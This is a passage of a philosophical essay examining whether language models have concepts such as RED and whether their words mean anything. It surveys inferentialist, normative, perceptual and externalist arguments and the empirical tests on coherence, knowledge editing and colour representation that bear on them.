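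These attitudes need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in the first concept having caused her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that no state of a language model could play this role. Before the model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters that often aren't meaningful units. The model then represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any implicit beliefs the model has would be about which tokens go together.

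The point about vectors is true only of the model's first step. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, older programs such as Word2vec gave each word a single fixed vector, but modern models compute a representation that depends on the surrounding words. The vectors for "bat" in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket start out the same and then diverge. If one of these later states causes the model to write "bat", that state seems to do what Sita's concept does. The argument from training looks like another case of the redescription fallacy.

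Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these later states also have endlessly many possible interpretations. But so do the states of Sita's brain, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that one of her concepts is about the animal. Whatever makes her concept about the animal might also determine what the model's states are about, and inferential role is one candidate.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example of "and" to argue that following inference rules is not enough to give a word its meaning. Suppose a model's outputs perfectly follow the introduction and elimination rules for "and". An electronic AND-gate has the same structure, because it outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Yet 1 and 0 might stand for high and low voltage, or for a bright and a dim light, and no one would say the gate has the concept of conjunction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the rules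 give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins already express propositions, and they think a model's sentences do not.

A further problem for inferentialists is that the pattern of states doesn't even settle whether the gate computes "and" or "or". If 1 stands for "true", it computes "and". If 1 stands for "false", it computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. For a thinker, acceptance settles which word is meant, because someone who accepts "A and B" is thereby ready to accept A, while someone who accepts "A or B" is not. A gate accepts nothing, so an inferentialist who uses this answer must show that a model accepts some of what it writes.

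However, the last step of the reply depends on the argument about intentions, which was meant to show that the model's sentences express no propositions. A holist thinks that "the rash is red", "it itches" and "and" get their contents together, from their places in one system of inferences. The gate has no such system, so it is not a clear counterexample to holism.

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the nurse could still learn from the assistant. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, they will take "bat" to mean the animal, because only that meaning would answer the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

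### Conforming to a rule and being bound by it

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" uses Brandom's theory to argue against models, and Sambrotta (2026) presents and extends that argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. Following a rule differs from behaving in a way that happens to fit it. A model's outputs may fit the rules of inference extremely well, but training has given it only statistical patterns in the use of tokens. When people correct a child, they treat her as having undertaken a commitment that she must defend or give up. Sambrotta concludes that a model only simulates assertion, since nobody can hold it to a commitment in this way.

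The contrast with children is less sharp than this suggests. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use theory of meaning and generative AI*, describe how Sellars avoided a regress. If learning a language required obeying rules that learners already understood, they would need an earlier language in which to state those rules. Sellars proposed that adults shape learners' behaviour by selective reinforcement, until the learners move from "whales are mammals" to "whales do not lay eggs" without having any rule in mind. Only later can they state the rule and criticise people who break it. So acquiring inferences through reinforcement doesn't by itself mean that a system will never do more than conform to rules.

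Arai and Tsugawa look for a normative element in post-training, where people rank a model's responses. Engineers first train a separate program, the reward model, to give each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair of responses that a person has ranked, they try to reduce

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, preferred) − *r*(*x*, other)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

If both responses get the same score, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. The engineers then train the language model to write responses that score well. The loss depends on which response a person preferred, but not on why. A response that called the rash both red and colourless might have lost because it was contradictory or because it was rude. Training on rankings can therefore teach a model to avoid incompatible claims, but the people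 who rank its responses aren't holding it answerable for a particular claim.

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible to them. A system is sensitive to norms if it tracks them and adjusts when it breaks them. It is responsible to norms if it also recognises that they bind it, treats its claims as its own commitments and can answer for them. Leighton thinks that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible to them. A model that gets the capital of Australia wrong may apologise when a user points out that it is Canberra, then make the same mistake in the next conversation, without any pressure to reconcile the two answers. On this view the commitments belong to the people who build, deploy and use the model.

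This example is weaker if the believer is the agent in a single conversation, as Chalmers proposes. The agent in the next conversation never received the correction, so it has nothing to reconcile. A fairer test would look for contradictions within one conversation. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, ran a similar test on one model. Muhammad treated the model's stance on a question as a set of commitments, then pushed the model towards morally loaded vocabulary and stipulated a finding that clashed with one of the stance's premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly retract what it had claimed. This is a single case study, and Muhammad draws a modest conclusion.

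Content may not require responsibility. Leighton compares a model's outputs to maps and diagrams, which have content because people use them to draw conclusions and correct them when they are wrong. That would explain how "the rash is red" can mean what it does when the nurse uses it. It would not show that the assistant believes the rash is red, just as a map can show a hospital on the corner without believing that one is there. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, goes further and argues that any AI system that can ask for and give reasons belongs in the space of reasons.

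If Marchettoni is right, the question becomes how well models can draw the right inferences. Their ability to do so matters to the other side of the debate too. Paul Horwich's theory has no irreducible norms, so a speaker who uses a word roughly as the community does needs no special inner state to mean the same by it. Someone who thinks content requires commitment would still expect a committed speaker to draw most of the right inferences.

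### What a test of inferential role has to check

Asking the assistant whether a red rash is coloured is a weak test, because a program that answered "yes" to every question would pass. Researchers need several kinds of question, each of which detects a different shortcut.

| Check | Question after "the rash is red" | Expected answer | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Is the rash coloured? | Yes | Always answering "no" |
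| Incompatibility | Is it green all over? | No | Always answering "yes" |
| Contrapositive | If a rash had no colour, could it be red? | No | Linking "red" to "coloured" in one direction only |
| Paraphrase | Is red the colour of the rash? | Yes | Relying on the exact wording |
| Independence | Does the patient own a cat? | Unknown | Treating every claim as connected |

"If P, then Q" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not Q, then not P", but one form might have appeared far more often than the other in a model's training text. It is also easy to overlook that some claims are independent of each other. If a model became more confident that a patient owned a cat whenever it accepted that the patient's rash was red, it would be drawing an inference that the content does not license.

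When a model gives probabilities instead of plain answers, the same relations become inequalities:

P(red) ≤ P(coloured)

P(red all over) + P(green all over) ≤ 1

A model that is 0.9 confident that the rash is red and 0.8 confident that it is coloured is incoherent, because a rash can't be red without being coloured. Whether the rash is red makes no difference, so researchers can measure coherence even when they don't know the facts.

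Consistency scores also need a baseline. Suppose a model answers two equivalent yes-or-no questions, gets each of them right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. It will give matching answers with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

This model would score 82% even if its two answers were unconnected. The evidence that one belief lies behind both answers is therefore how far the score exceeds what the model's accuracy alone would produce.

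If researchers ask all the questions in one conversation, the model can copy its earlier answers. If they start a new conversation for each question, they may be comparing different agents, and most chatbots also generate words partly at random. One solution is to save the conversation after the assistant writes "the rash is red", make several copies, and ask one question in each copy.

### What the tests have found

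Peter Hase and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). They checked whether models' answers stayed the same under paraphrase and respected logical relations between claims. They also checked whether changing one answer left unrelated answers unchanged. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Those models were tiny by current standards, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

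In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave true-or-false deduction questions to three leading models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. The questions came from PrOntoQA, a dataset whose problems use small systems of categories, often with invented names. For example, a model might be told that every wumpus is a tumpus and that no tumpus is red, and then have to judge whether a particular wumpus is red. Performance improved from each date to the next. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute the first improvement to hidden prompts that made models write out intermediate steps, and say that "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, made the second possible. Developers have released much stronger models since June 2025, so these results probably understate what models can now do.

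Invented names stop a model from relying on facts it has memorised, which makes such questions a good test of "every", "no" and "if". For the same reason, the questions reveal little about RED. A model could solve the wumpus problem just as easily if "red" were another invented word. *The Geometry of Reasoning* traces how models' internal states change from step to step when they are given the same deductions about different subjects, to see whether the models have learned logic rather than surface patterns. This design has a similar limitation, because it isolates what the deductions have in common, whereas the content of RED lies partly in inferences that don't carry over to other subjects.

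Models do better when they write out their steps, but whether this matters depends on the theory. Brandom requires a thinker to be able to work out what follows from a claim, and he sets no time limit. Peacocke requires some transitions to be primitively compelling, so a thinker who had to reason her way from "A and B" to A would not meet his condition for conjunction. A test of Peacocke's condition would have to use models that answer without writing out steps. It would also have to be limited to the simplest inferences, since people need paper for long deductions too.

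### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Another way to find out what a model infers from a claim is to give it a false one and see what else changes. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treated part of the network as a lookup table, in which a matrix of weights *W* turns a pattern of activity *k*, standing for a subject, into another pattern *v*, carrying facts about it:

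*Wk* = *v*.

They then changed *W* slightly so that the pattern for the Eiffel Tower led the model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome".

If an edit made a model believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy, deny that it is in France and give different directions to it. It should still place the Louvre in Paris and give the same height for the tower. Researchers need to score the consequences of the edit separately from the unrelated facts, because an edit that moved every French monument to Rome would get all the consequences right but also change unrelated facts, such as the location of the Louvre.

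It is hard to decide what belongs in each group. Before the edit, the model presumably accepted that the tower and the Louvre are in the same city. After it, the model can either give up that claim or conclude that the Louvre is in Rome too. Logic only forbids keeping all the conflicting claims, as Harman pointed out about inference in general. Most people would keep the Louvre in Paris because that requires fewer changes, but this is a judgment about sensible revision and not part of the meaning of "Rome".

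Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences on a larger scale, with about 5,000 edits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The leading methods for changing weights failed to make consistent changes to the models' answers. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them.

It would be a mistake to blame the models for all of this. An edit changes one association and leaves untouched the places where the network stores related facts. A person whose neurons a surgeon had altered in the same way might also name Rome when asked about the tower and then describe the walk from the Seine. The failures suggest that the editors did not create a belief, but not that the model is unable to draw the inferences. The result for prompts is more relevant to the assistant, since it learns about the patient's rash from the conversation and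 not from its weights. (Whether an implanted claim survives when somebody argues against it is a different matter.)

### Whether coherence norms apply

All these tests assume that a model which contradicts itself has gone wrong. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues question this in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), arguing that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. A model that has had only pretraining should continue the opening of an astronomy textbook with the Earth going round the Sun, and the opening of a medieval treatise with the Sun going round the Earth. Both continuations are good predictions, even though they contradict each other. But when an assistant that engineers have trained further to give accurate answers contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be inaccurate.

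Hofweber and colleagues also apply norms to degrees of belief, which they derive from a model's next-token probabilities. In a simple version, we ask the assistant whether the rash is red and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If these are 0.72 and 0.08, with the rest going to other tokens, its degree of belief that the rash is red would be 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. We could then check whether it is at least as confident that the rash is coloured.

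A norm can apply to a system that doesn't recognise it, just as a clock can show the wrong time. So Hofweber and colleagues can disagree with Sambrotta about whether an incoherent model has made a mistake, while agreeing that the model has no sense of being bound by anything. This weaker kind of norm seems enough for testing inferential role.

### Which failures count against RED

An assistant that has the concept RED can still be wrong about red things. Poibeau makes a related point about reference in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, that a model's words might refer successfully even when what it writes is false or changes from one occasion to the next. We therefore need to distinguish mistakes about red things from signs that the assistant is not thinking about redness at all.

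| What the assistant does | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| Calls pale skin red because of a red lamp, then draws the usual conclusions | A false belief about this rash |
| Concludes that a red rash must be infected | A false belief about rashes |
| Doubts that a red rash is erythematous | Poor knowledge of a medical word |
| Gets contrapositives wrong on every subject | Difficulty with "if" and "not" |
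| Often agrees that things are red all over and green all over | Poor grasp of colour concepts |
| Reasons well about other colours but not about red | Poor grasp of RED |

Only failures in the last two rows count much against attributing the concept. Researchers have to vary one thing at a time to tell which row a failure belongs in. If the assistant agrees that a rash could be red but colourless, they can ask whether something could be square but shapeless. If it fails there too, the problem probably isn't specific to RED. They can also shorten the question or remove the rest of the conversation, since a long exchange may hide an ability the assistant has.

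How often a failure occurs also matters. Williamson's examples make it implausible that any single inference is necessary for having a concept, and a tired doctor might agree to something absurd. If the assistant accepted that a rash was red and green all over in one of a hundred copies of the conversation, and rejected it in the rest, it would be natural to call the error a slip. If it accepted the combination in half of the copies, its use of "red" would rule out "green" no better than chance.

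Even if the assistant passed all these checks, its RED would still look much like BLUE, as Block's comparison of the two words implies. The two differ mostly in ordinary knowledge, such as that sunburnt skin often turns red. An assistant could get a few such facts wrong and still have the concept, as blind adults do when they name a different colour for stop signs. But if it got nearly all of them wrong, or gave answers that are right for blue, it would be hard to argue that "the rash is red" expressed a belief about redness, even if the assistant never contradicted itself.

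## Whether language models can recognise things or borrow content from speakers

A language model might correctly write that blood, sunburn and ripe tomatoes are red even if it has never received an image of any of them. If having the concept RED requires being able to recognise red things, such knowledge is not enough. Engineers could try to give the model this ability by providing images. Or perhaps the model doesn't need the ability, because people often use words successfully for things they can't identify, relying on others who can.

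### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of a language cannot, even in principle, learn what the language means. They define form as the observable part of a language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between form and what speakers want to convey, which is usually about something other than language. Texts contain only form, so a system that learns which forms go together has learned only about form.

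In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A's messages itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, and it can connect the signal for "coconut" only with other signals.

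Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when A needed help with something new, such as fending off a bear with sticks. Current assistants answer such requests easily, though they learned from far more text than two people could exchange. The main argument does not depend on that prediction, since a system might produce useful advice about bears without its words being about bears.

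Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that a statistical analysis can uncover features that its data never mention. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors a small network had learned for words roughly obeyed equations such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Nobody had marked any word in the training text as masculine or feminine, so text carries some information about meaning that a model can extract. But this information is still about how words relate to other words. Grindrod grants that a model could learn that no queen is a king without anything in it connecting "queen" with actual queens.

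### How much colour there is in text

Several experiments have tested how much a model can learn about perception from text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses one by Abdou and colleagues from 2021. They gave colour words to three models that had learned only from text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA), and recorded the activations. They then compared these with CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates: how light it is, how red or green, and how yellow or blue. Distances in CIELAB roughly match how different colours look to people. For example, the standard red of a computer screen is at about (53, 80, 67), orange at (75, 24, 79) and blue at (32, 79, −108), so

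distance from red to orange = √(22² + 56² + 12²) ≈ 61

distance from red to blue = √(21² + 1² + 175²) ≈ 176.

If a model has learned how colours resemble each other, its activations should be more alike for the names of similar colours, such as "red" and "orange", than for those of less similar ones, such as "red" and "blue". Abdou and colleagues found a modest but statistically significant match between similarity in activations and similarity in colour.

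Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended the idea beyond colour in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They described pairs of stimuli to GPT models in text (using web colour codes for colours, for instance) and asked the models to rate how similar the two stimuli were. The ratings correlated with people's for colour, pitch, loudness, taste, consonants and timbre. They could reconstruct the colour wheel from the colour ratings, with violet next to red even though the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum.

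Since web pages discuss colour codes, a model might have memorised which codes go with which names. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick controlled for this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour codes with their names and asked it to name others. In one condition they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but neighbouring colours stayed neighbours. In another they assigned the names at random. GPT-3 did much better with the rotation than with the random assignment, which suggests that it used what it had learned about how colours are related and needed only a few examples to apply that knowledge to the new names.

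Xu and colleagues found limits to what text conveys in a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025). They asked models to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated on the same features in two large surveys. In one, 829 people rated features such as how pleasant or concrete each word's meaning was. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced what the word refers to through each sense and through actions with each part of the body. The models agreed with people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least on motor features. Models trained partly on images came closer to people on features related to vision. However, those models also differed from the others in size and design, so images may not explain the whole improvement, and Marjieh and colleagues found no improvement specific to vision when they compared GPT-4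 with earlier models.

None of these studies tested recognition. Even the ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues were answers to questions about words, and someone who misjudges how much walking involves the torso can still recognise a person walking. The positive results are no better evidence that models can recognise things. A text-only model that has learned how colours are arranged still receives no input from a red surface, much as a person with an accurate map of a city may not know where on it they are standing. Naming colour codes comes closer to recognition, but the model is working from codes, like the technician who sorts paint by spectrometer readings.

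Having such a map may not be enough for a model to represent colours. Structural correspondences are easy to find, as Newman's objection to Russell showed. Williams therefore requires that a system exploit the correspondence, so that it succeeds at a task because the two structures match. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus are active in particular places, and the connections between them mirror which places are next to each other. According to several models of route planning, the rat finds a short way home because of that match.

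For a text-only model, the match with colours could be a coincidence or a by-product of learning how people use words. People use "red" and "orange" in similar contexts partly because the colours look similar, so a model that matches these patterns in order to predict words will also match the colours to some extent. To show that the model represents colours, researchers would need a task on which having the colours right explains its success better than having the word patterns right does. Williams thinks it is an open empirical question whether text-only models do anything of this kind.

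### What images change

A multimodal model does receive something from the rash. Its image encoder turns a photograph into a series of vectors, which the language model processes along with the vectors for words. Such models can describe most ordinary photographs well. The failures researchers have found are more informative, because they show that a model can give the right label for the wrong reason.

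In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models tasks that people find trivial, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or which letter of a word is circled. On average the models got fewer than 60% right. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe logo. When models were asked to count the stripes, or the legs of an animal with one too many, they were right only about 17% of the time. They mostly gave the number that would have been correct for the normal logo or animal.

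The trouble sometimes lies outside the encoder. Yuhui Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models of this kind were worse at classifying images than CLIP, an image encoder that many of them contain. The models' activations contained the necessary information, but the models could not use it well until they had trained on more examples of classification. Yijun Liang and colleagues tested 32 models on colour in *ColorBench* (2025). A larger language model improved the scores more than a larger image encoder did, and writing out intermediate steps also improved them, which is odd if the task is just to see what colour something is.

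Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores are a poor guide to what an assistant can now do. But researchers could use the same method as with the four-striped logo to test whether a model recognises redness. Most pictures of tomatoes show red ones, so a model could call them red by recognising the fruit. Researchers would have to recolour the tomato blue and see whether the answer changes. With the patient's photograph, they should change the colour of the skin while keeping the message the same, and then change the message from "my allergic rash" to "my bruise" while keeping the photograph the same. If the assistant's answer depends on the message rather than the colour of the skin, the assistant is not recognising redness.

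Suppose the model's answer follows the colour. Peacocke's condition for RED also requires that the thinker judge something to be red for the reason that it looks red, and how a thing looks differs from what a light meter would record. In a photograph taken under bluish light, the pixels that show a strawberry may be grey, yet the strawberry looks red to us because our visual system allows for the light. A model that labels colours by pixel values would call the strawberry grey. A model that allows for the light, as we do, has an intermediate state that represents the surface's colour, and it bases its answer on that state.

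That is much of what Peacocke asks for, but it leaves out experience if experience has to be conscious. Someone who thinks that only a conscious visual experience can be a reason will deny that any current model meets Peacocke's condition until they have evidence that it is conscious, which no labelling test will provide. Others may accept any state that represents the surface as red and can be overruled by other information. Both can agree about everything the model does with the photograph, so the word "recognise" doesn't settle which of them is right.

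### Lavender by the front door

Nicholas Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* offers a different account of how concepts relate to perception. As Fisher explains it in *Distinctively Human*, a concept has two uses. People can use the concept LAVENDER in abstract reasoning, for example to infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple. They can also use it to access what they have stored in special-purpose systems for sight, smell, movement and feeling. Someone wondering whether to plant lavender by her front door can imagine how it would look there and the hum of the bees as she leaves the house, and then decide without first putting any of this into words. Shea describes concepts as plug-and-play devices because they plug into these systems and run simulations in them.

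Fisher argues that chatbots fail this test because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender, and so cannot simulate doing so. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory for facts about lavender, and only generate a probable continuation afresh for each prompt. She leaves open whether they can do the abstract part of the task.

The point about memory is the weaker one. A system can generate its answers afresh each time by drawing on stored information, as people often do, and the experiments that made a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome worked by changing associations stored in its weights. The point about the senses is right for text-only models. It needs more care for multimodal models, because Shea's test requires more than receiving images. To pass it when a user asks about planting lavender by a red door, a model would have to use its concepts to construct something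 like a view of the scene, and then get information from that view that it had not already represented in words.

In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea accepts that current chatbots do not simulate as people do, but he does not conclude that they lack concepts. He regards "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define in more than one way. We could require everything he finds in human thinking, including working memory and control over one's own attention, or only the ability to combine representations freely, in which case young children, some animals and some computer systems might qualify. He also wonders whether a model that has learned how colours resemble each other thereby has a special-purpose system for colour, in which it could run simulations. If so, even current models might have some capacity for sensory representation.

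Shea still thinks the difference between chatbots and people is deep. Simulation helps people with the frame problem, the problem of finding what is relevant to a decision without checking everything one knows. His reply implies that the disagreement with Fisher is partly about words, and that we cannot use plug-and-play to decide whether the assistant has RED. Plug-and-play can help explain what an assistant without it would be bad at, such as noticing that a rash has the same shape as the patient's watch strap when nobody has described either shape.

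### Elms and arthritis

People can think about many things they can neither recognise nor simulate. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some members of a community can tell which trees are elms, or test whether a metal is gold, and everyone else can use the words with the same reference because they belong to that community. He used his Twin Earth example, which compares two planets, to argue that reference also depends on surroundings.

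Tyler Burge applied this to beliefs in 1979, using the example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient also has many true beliefs about arthritis, and he gives up the mistaken one when his doctor corrects him. Burge then asks us to imagine that the patient's body and life were the same, but that doctors and everyone else used the word "arthritis" for a wider class of complaints, including the one in his thigh. The patient would then have said the same words and been right. Burge concludes that he would not have had beliefs about arthritis, because neither he nor anyone around him would have had a word for it. The contents of his beliefs would differ only because other people used the word differently.

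If this is right, recognition may be necessary for somebody in the community but not for every thinker who has the concept. Bender and Koller's octopus then looks like an unusual newcomer to a community of English speakers. Putnam did not extend the idea to machines. He thought a machine that only exchanged text would not refer to anything, since nothing in it, including its sentences about apples, had any dealings with apples. But Putnam could have referred to elms without ever knowingly dealing with one, so the objection has to be that the machine has no dealings with anything at all.

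### What the system is for

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots could share our concepts in the way Burge describes, but that GPT-3 could not. His main example was a chatbot that, like the clinic's assistant, asks patients about their symptoms and tells them what to do.

The argument begins with a theory on which part of a system represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it, and it has that function because the whole system needs the information to do its job. A medical chatbot's job is to give the right diagnosis. To do that, it would probably build up a record of the patient's condition, including, say, that she has a red patch on her calf. Errors in that part of the record tend to make the diagnosis wrong, so that part is about her calf. GPT-3's job was to continue a text in a likely way, and for that it needed only facts about words. It could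 answer that Richard I was king of England before John, but Butlin thought we could explain this by supposing that it represented how common such sentences are.

That gives the chatbot states that concern skin and redness, and Butlin then used Burge's idea to argue that these states could have the same content as our words. He thought it made little difference which account of borrowing we accept. On one account, borrowers adjust their use of a word when others correct them. A chatbot that called a felt-pen mark a "tattoo" could do this if a patient pointed out the mistake. On another account, what matters is that a state varies with something in the world, even if only through other people's reports. A chatbot could have a state that became active whenever a patient reported a headache, and this state would track headaches about as well as people's reports do.

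The distinction between chatbots and GPT-3 depends entirely on what each system is for. Butlin counted only functions that had guided how a system was made or later modified. Using a dictionary as a doorstop does not give it the function of stopping doors in this sense, and a clinic that used GPT-3 to assess patients would not have given it a medical function.

This raises a problem about how engineers now build assistants. Suppose a clinic takes a general model, instructs it to assess patients' skin and connects it to the clinic's records, but changes none of its weights. The clinic designed the assistant for a medical purpose, so the assistant has a medical function. But nothing has shaped the model's internal states for that purpose. If a part gets its function from the whole, these states may represent redness when the model works in the assistant but not when it completes a crossword.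 If a function requires a history of selection, they may not represent redness in either case.

Further training could provide that history. As Millière and Buckner report, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can give a model functions that concern the world. If the people who rate the model's answers reward accuracy, training selects internal states because they help the model give accurate answers about the world. On this view, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A text-only model could represent it after the right training, and a model that takes photographs as input might not if nothing in its training depended on what they showed.

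Grindrod agrees that prediction alone gives a model no function that concerns the world, since a model could become just as good at predicting an invented language whose words referred to nothing. But he doubts that training on human ratings makes the difference between having and lacking meaning, because it is a small addition to pretraining and models were already impressive without it.

That objection does not seem strong. The features that make a model impressive may have little to do with what its states are for. If someone grinds the tip of an old kitchen knife into a screwdriver, the tool is now for turning screws, even though nearly all of its shape comes from the cutler. Later training has also become a larger part of how developers make models, and much of it uses tasks where success doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the answer.

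What matters more is what the training rewards. Suppose that people rate an assistant's descriptions of rashes without seeing the rashes. They can reward only what sounds plausible, and any function that results will concern plausible descriptions. If instead the reward depends on a dermatologist's examination of the same patients, the assistant does better when its states match the patients' skin. On a theory like Butlin's, the second assistant would have a much stronger claim to have states about redness, even if the two usually wrote the same things. (According to Grindrod, Butlin has since changed his view.)

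### Meaning that does not come from the model's mind

Grindrod thinks that these arguments start with the wrong question. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", and they have separate theories of it for mental states and for words. A theory for mental states would give the conditions under which, for example, a state in someone's head is about redness. But speakers do not have to create the meanings of their words, because the language existed before them. So Grindrod suggests that we find out whether a model's sentences mean anything by asking what it takes to use an existing language.

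Grindrod tries two theories. The first, from Gareth Evans, divides the users of a name into producers, who know its bearer and can add information about it, and consumers, who rely on the information producers have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of all their words. They have stored much of the information associated with each name, and even early models could often classify a name in a sentence as that of a person, a place or an organisation. They also depend on people who deal directly with the things the words refer to, so the proposal preserves part of Bender and Koller's point.

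Ruth Millikan's theory requires even less of a speaker's mind. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that a particular use of the word has its meaning because it belongs to this history. When an ant's tracks happen to spell a sentence, the usefulness of the words does not help explain the tracks. Grindrod argues that it does help explain a model's output, because the model has analysed in great detail when people use each word. A program that only picks the word that most often follows the previous one has not done this. But it is hard to see where the boundary between the program and the model lies, since even the most common next word is common because people found it useful to say.

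Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular practice of using a name, partly because many names have several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might settle which bearer a model's use of a name refers to. This changes Evans's theory considerably, so the result is better described as Grindrod's view than as an application of Evans's.

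Steffen Koch reached a similar conclusion using Saul Kripke's theory of names. On that theory, a name refers to whatever someone originally gave it to, and a chain of speakers passes that reference on. Kripke required that each speaker intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Koch accepts that models have no intentions, but he thinks their design keeps the reference constant instead, because engineers build them to go on using words as the texts they learned from use them. Jessica Pepp, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

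In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects to Koch's claim about design. Models learn words by building vectors from statistics, which is not obviously how people learn them, and they do not do everything with words that people do. A training text might record someone pointing out a beach ball and calling it red, but a model without perception cannot describe a ball in front of it as red, as that speaker did. Green also thinks that Koch makes the intention requirement too easy to meet if he asks only that a speaker not intend to use the name differently. If a woman who kept saying "Barack Obama" told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him.

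The beach ball example shows that models do not use "red" in all the ways people do. It is weaker evidence that the word refers to something different when a model uses it, because a person who has never seen the ball can repeat that it was red and refer to the same colour.

Green's own proposal avoids the question of intention. It uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Green can perform a phatic act with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" if he knows which word is the noun and which is the verb, even if he doesn't know that it means that the dog barks. The sentence still has its meaning when he utters it, and what he utters is true if the dog barks. Since models are plainly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their ordinary meanings. Unlike Koch's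 theory, this proposal covers words such as "and" and "might" as well as names.

The argument is good, but the Swahili example shows that its conclusion is modest. Uttering a sentence that means that the dog barks does not make Green believe that the dog barks, and nothing follows about what he does believe. Similarly, all these theories could be right about the assistant's sentence "the rash is red" even if, as with a map, there were no belief behind it. If there is a belief, we still need to know whether it gets its content from the sentence.

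### How much a thinker can borrow

Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that beliefs often take their content from sentences. He describes Bob, who thinks that the office of president is hereditary and that Franklin Pierce was a baseball player. When a friend he trusts tells him that Pierce was the 14th president of the United States, Bob accepts the sentence and comes to believe what it says. Bob has the concept PRESIDENT although he is wrong about most of what matters to that concept. Speaks holds that it takes very little to be competent with a word, and that a competent speaker can acquire beliefs just by accepting sentences that contain it.

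Many philosophers would say that Bob defers to people who know more, but if deferring means having a certain intention, it is hard to say which one. Bob might intend his thought to be about the property of being president, but to intend that, he would already have to be able to think about being president. He might instead intend to mean whatever English speakers mean by "president". Hardly anyone has such intentions about their own thoughts, and Speaks notes that intending is not enough. A student does not come to understand Frege by resolving that his beliefs about Frege will have the same content as a famous scholar's.

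An intention of this second kind would also require the thinker to have some concepts that were not borrowed in the same way, such as WORD and SPEAKER. A text-only model might conceivably have these, since it deals with words. But the requirement is too strong for people, because small children pick up words from adults long before they can think about what a word means.

A disposition to accept correction is more promising, and we can test for it, but it is not always necessary. Burge describes someone who comes to think that sofas are religious objects, not furniture, and that everybody else is mistaken about them. She will not accept correction, yet her belief is still about sofas. A model could also be too willing to accept correction. If the assistant started to call brown patches "red" whenever a patient insisted that this was the right word, its use of "red" would depend on the latest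 patient rather than on how English speakers use the word.

Gilbert Harman tried to explain borrowing without appealing to intentions. On his account, someone who cannot tell oaks from elms gets the meaning of "oak" through its connection with an expert's word, which gets its meaning from the expert's own concept. Speaks asks why the meaning should pass from the expert to the learner and not the other way. For language models, this question has a fairly good answer, because until recently people wrote nearly all of their training text. That answer will become less clear-cut as people and models learn more from text written by models.

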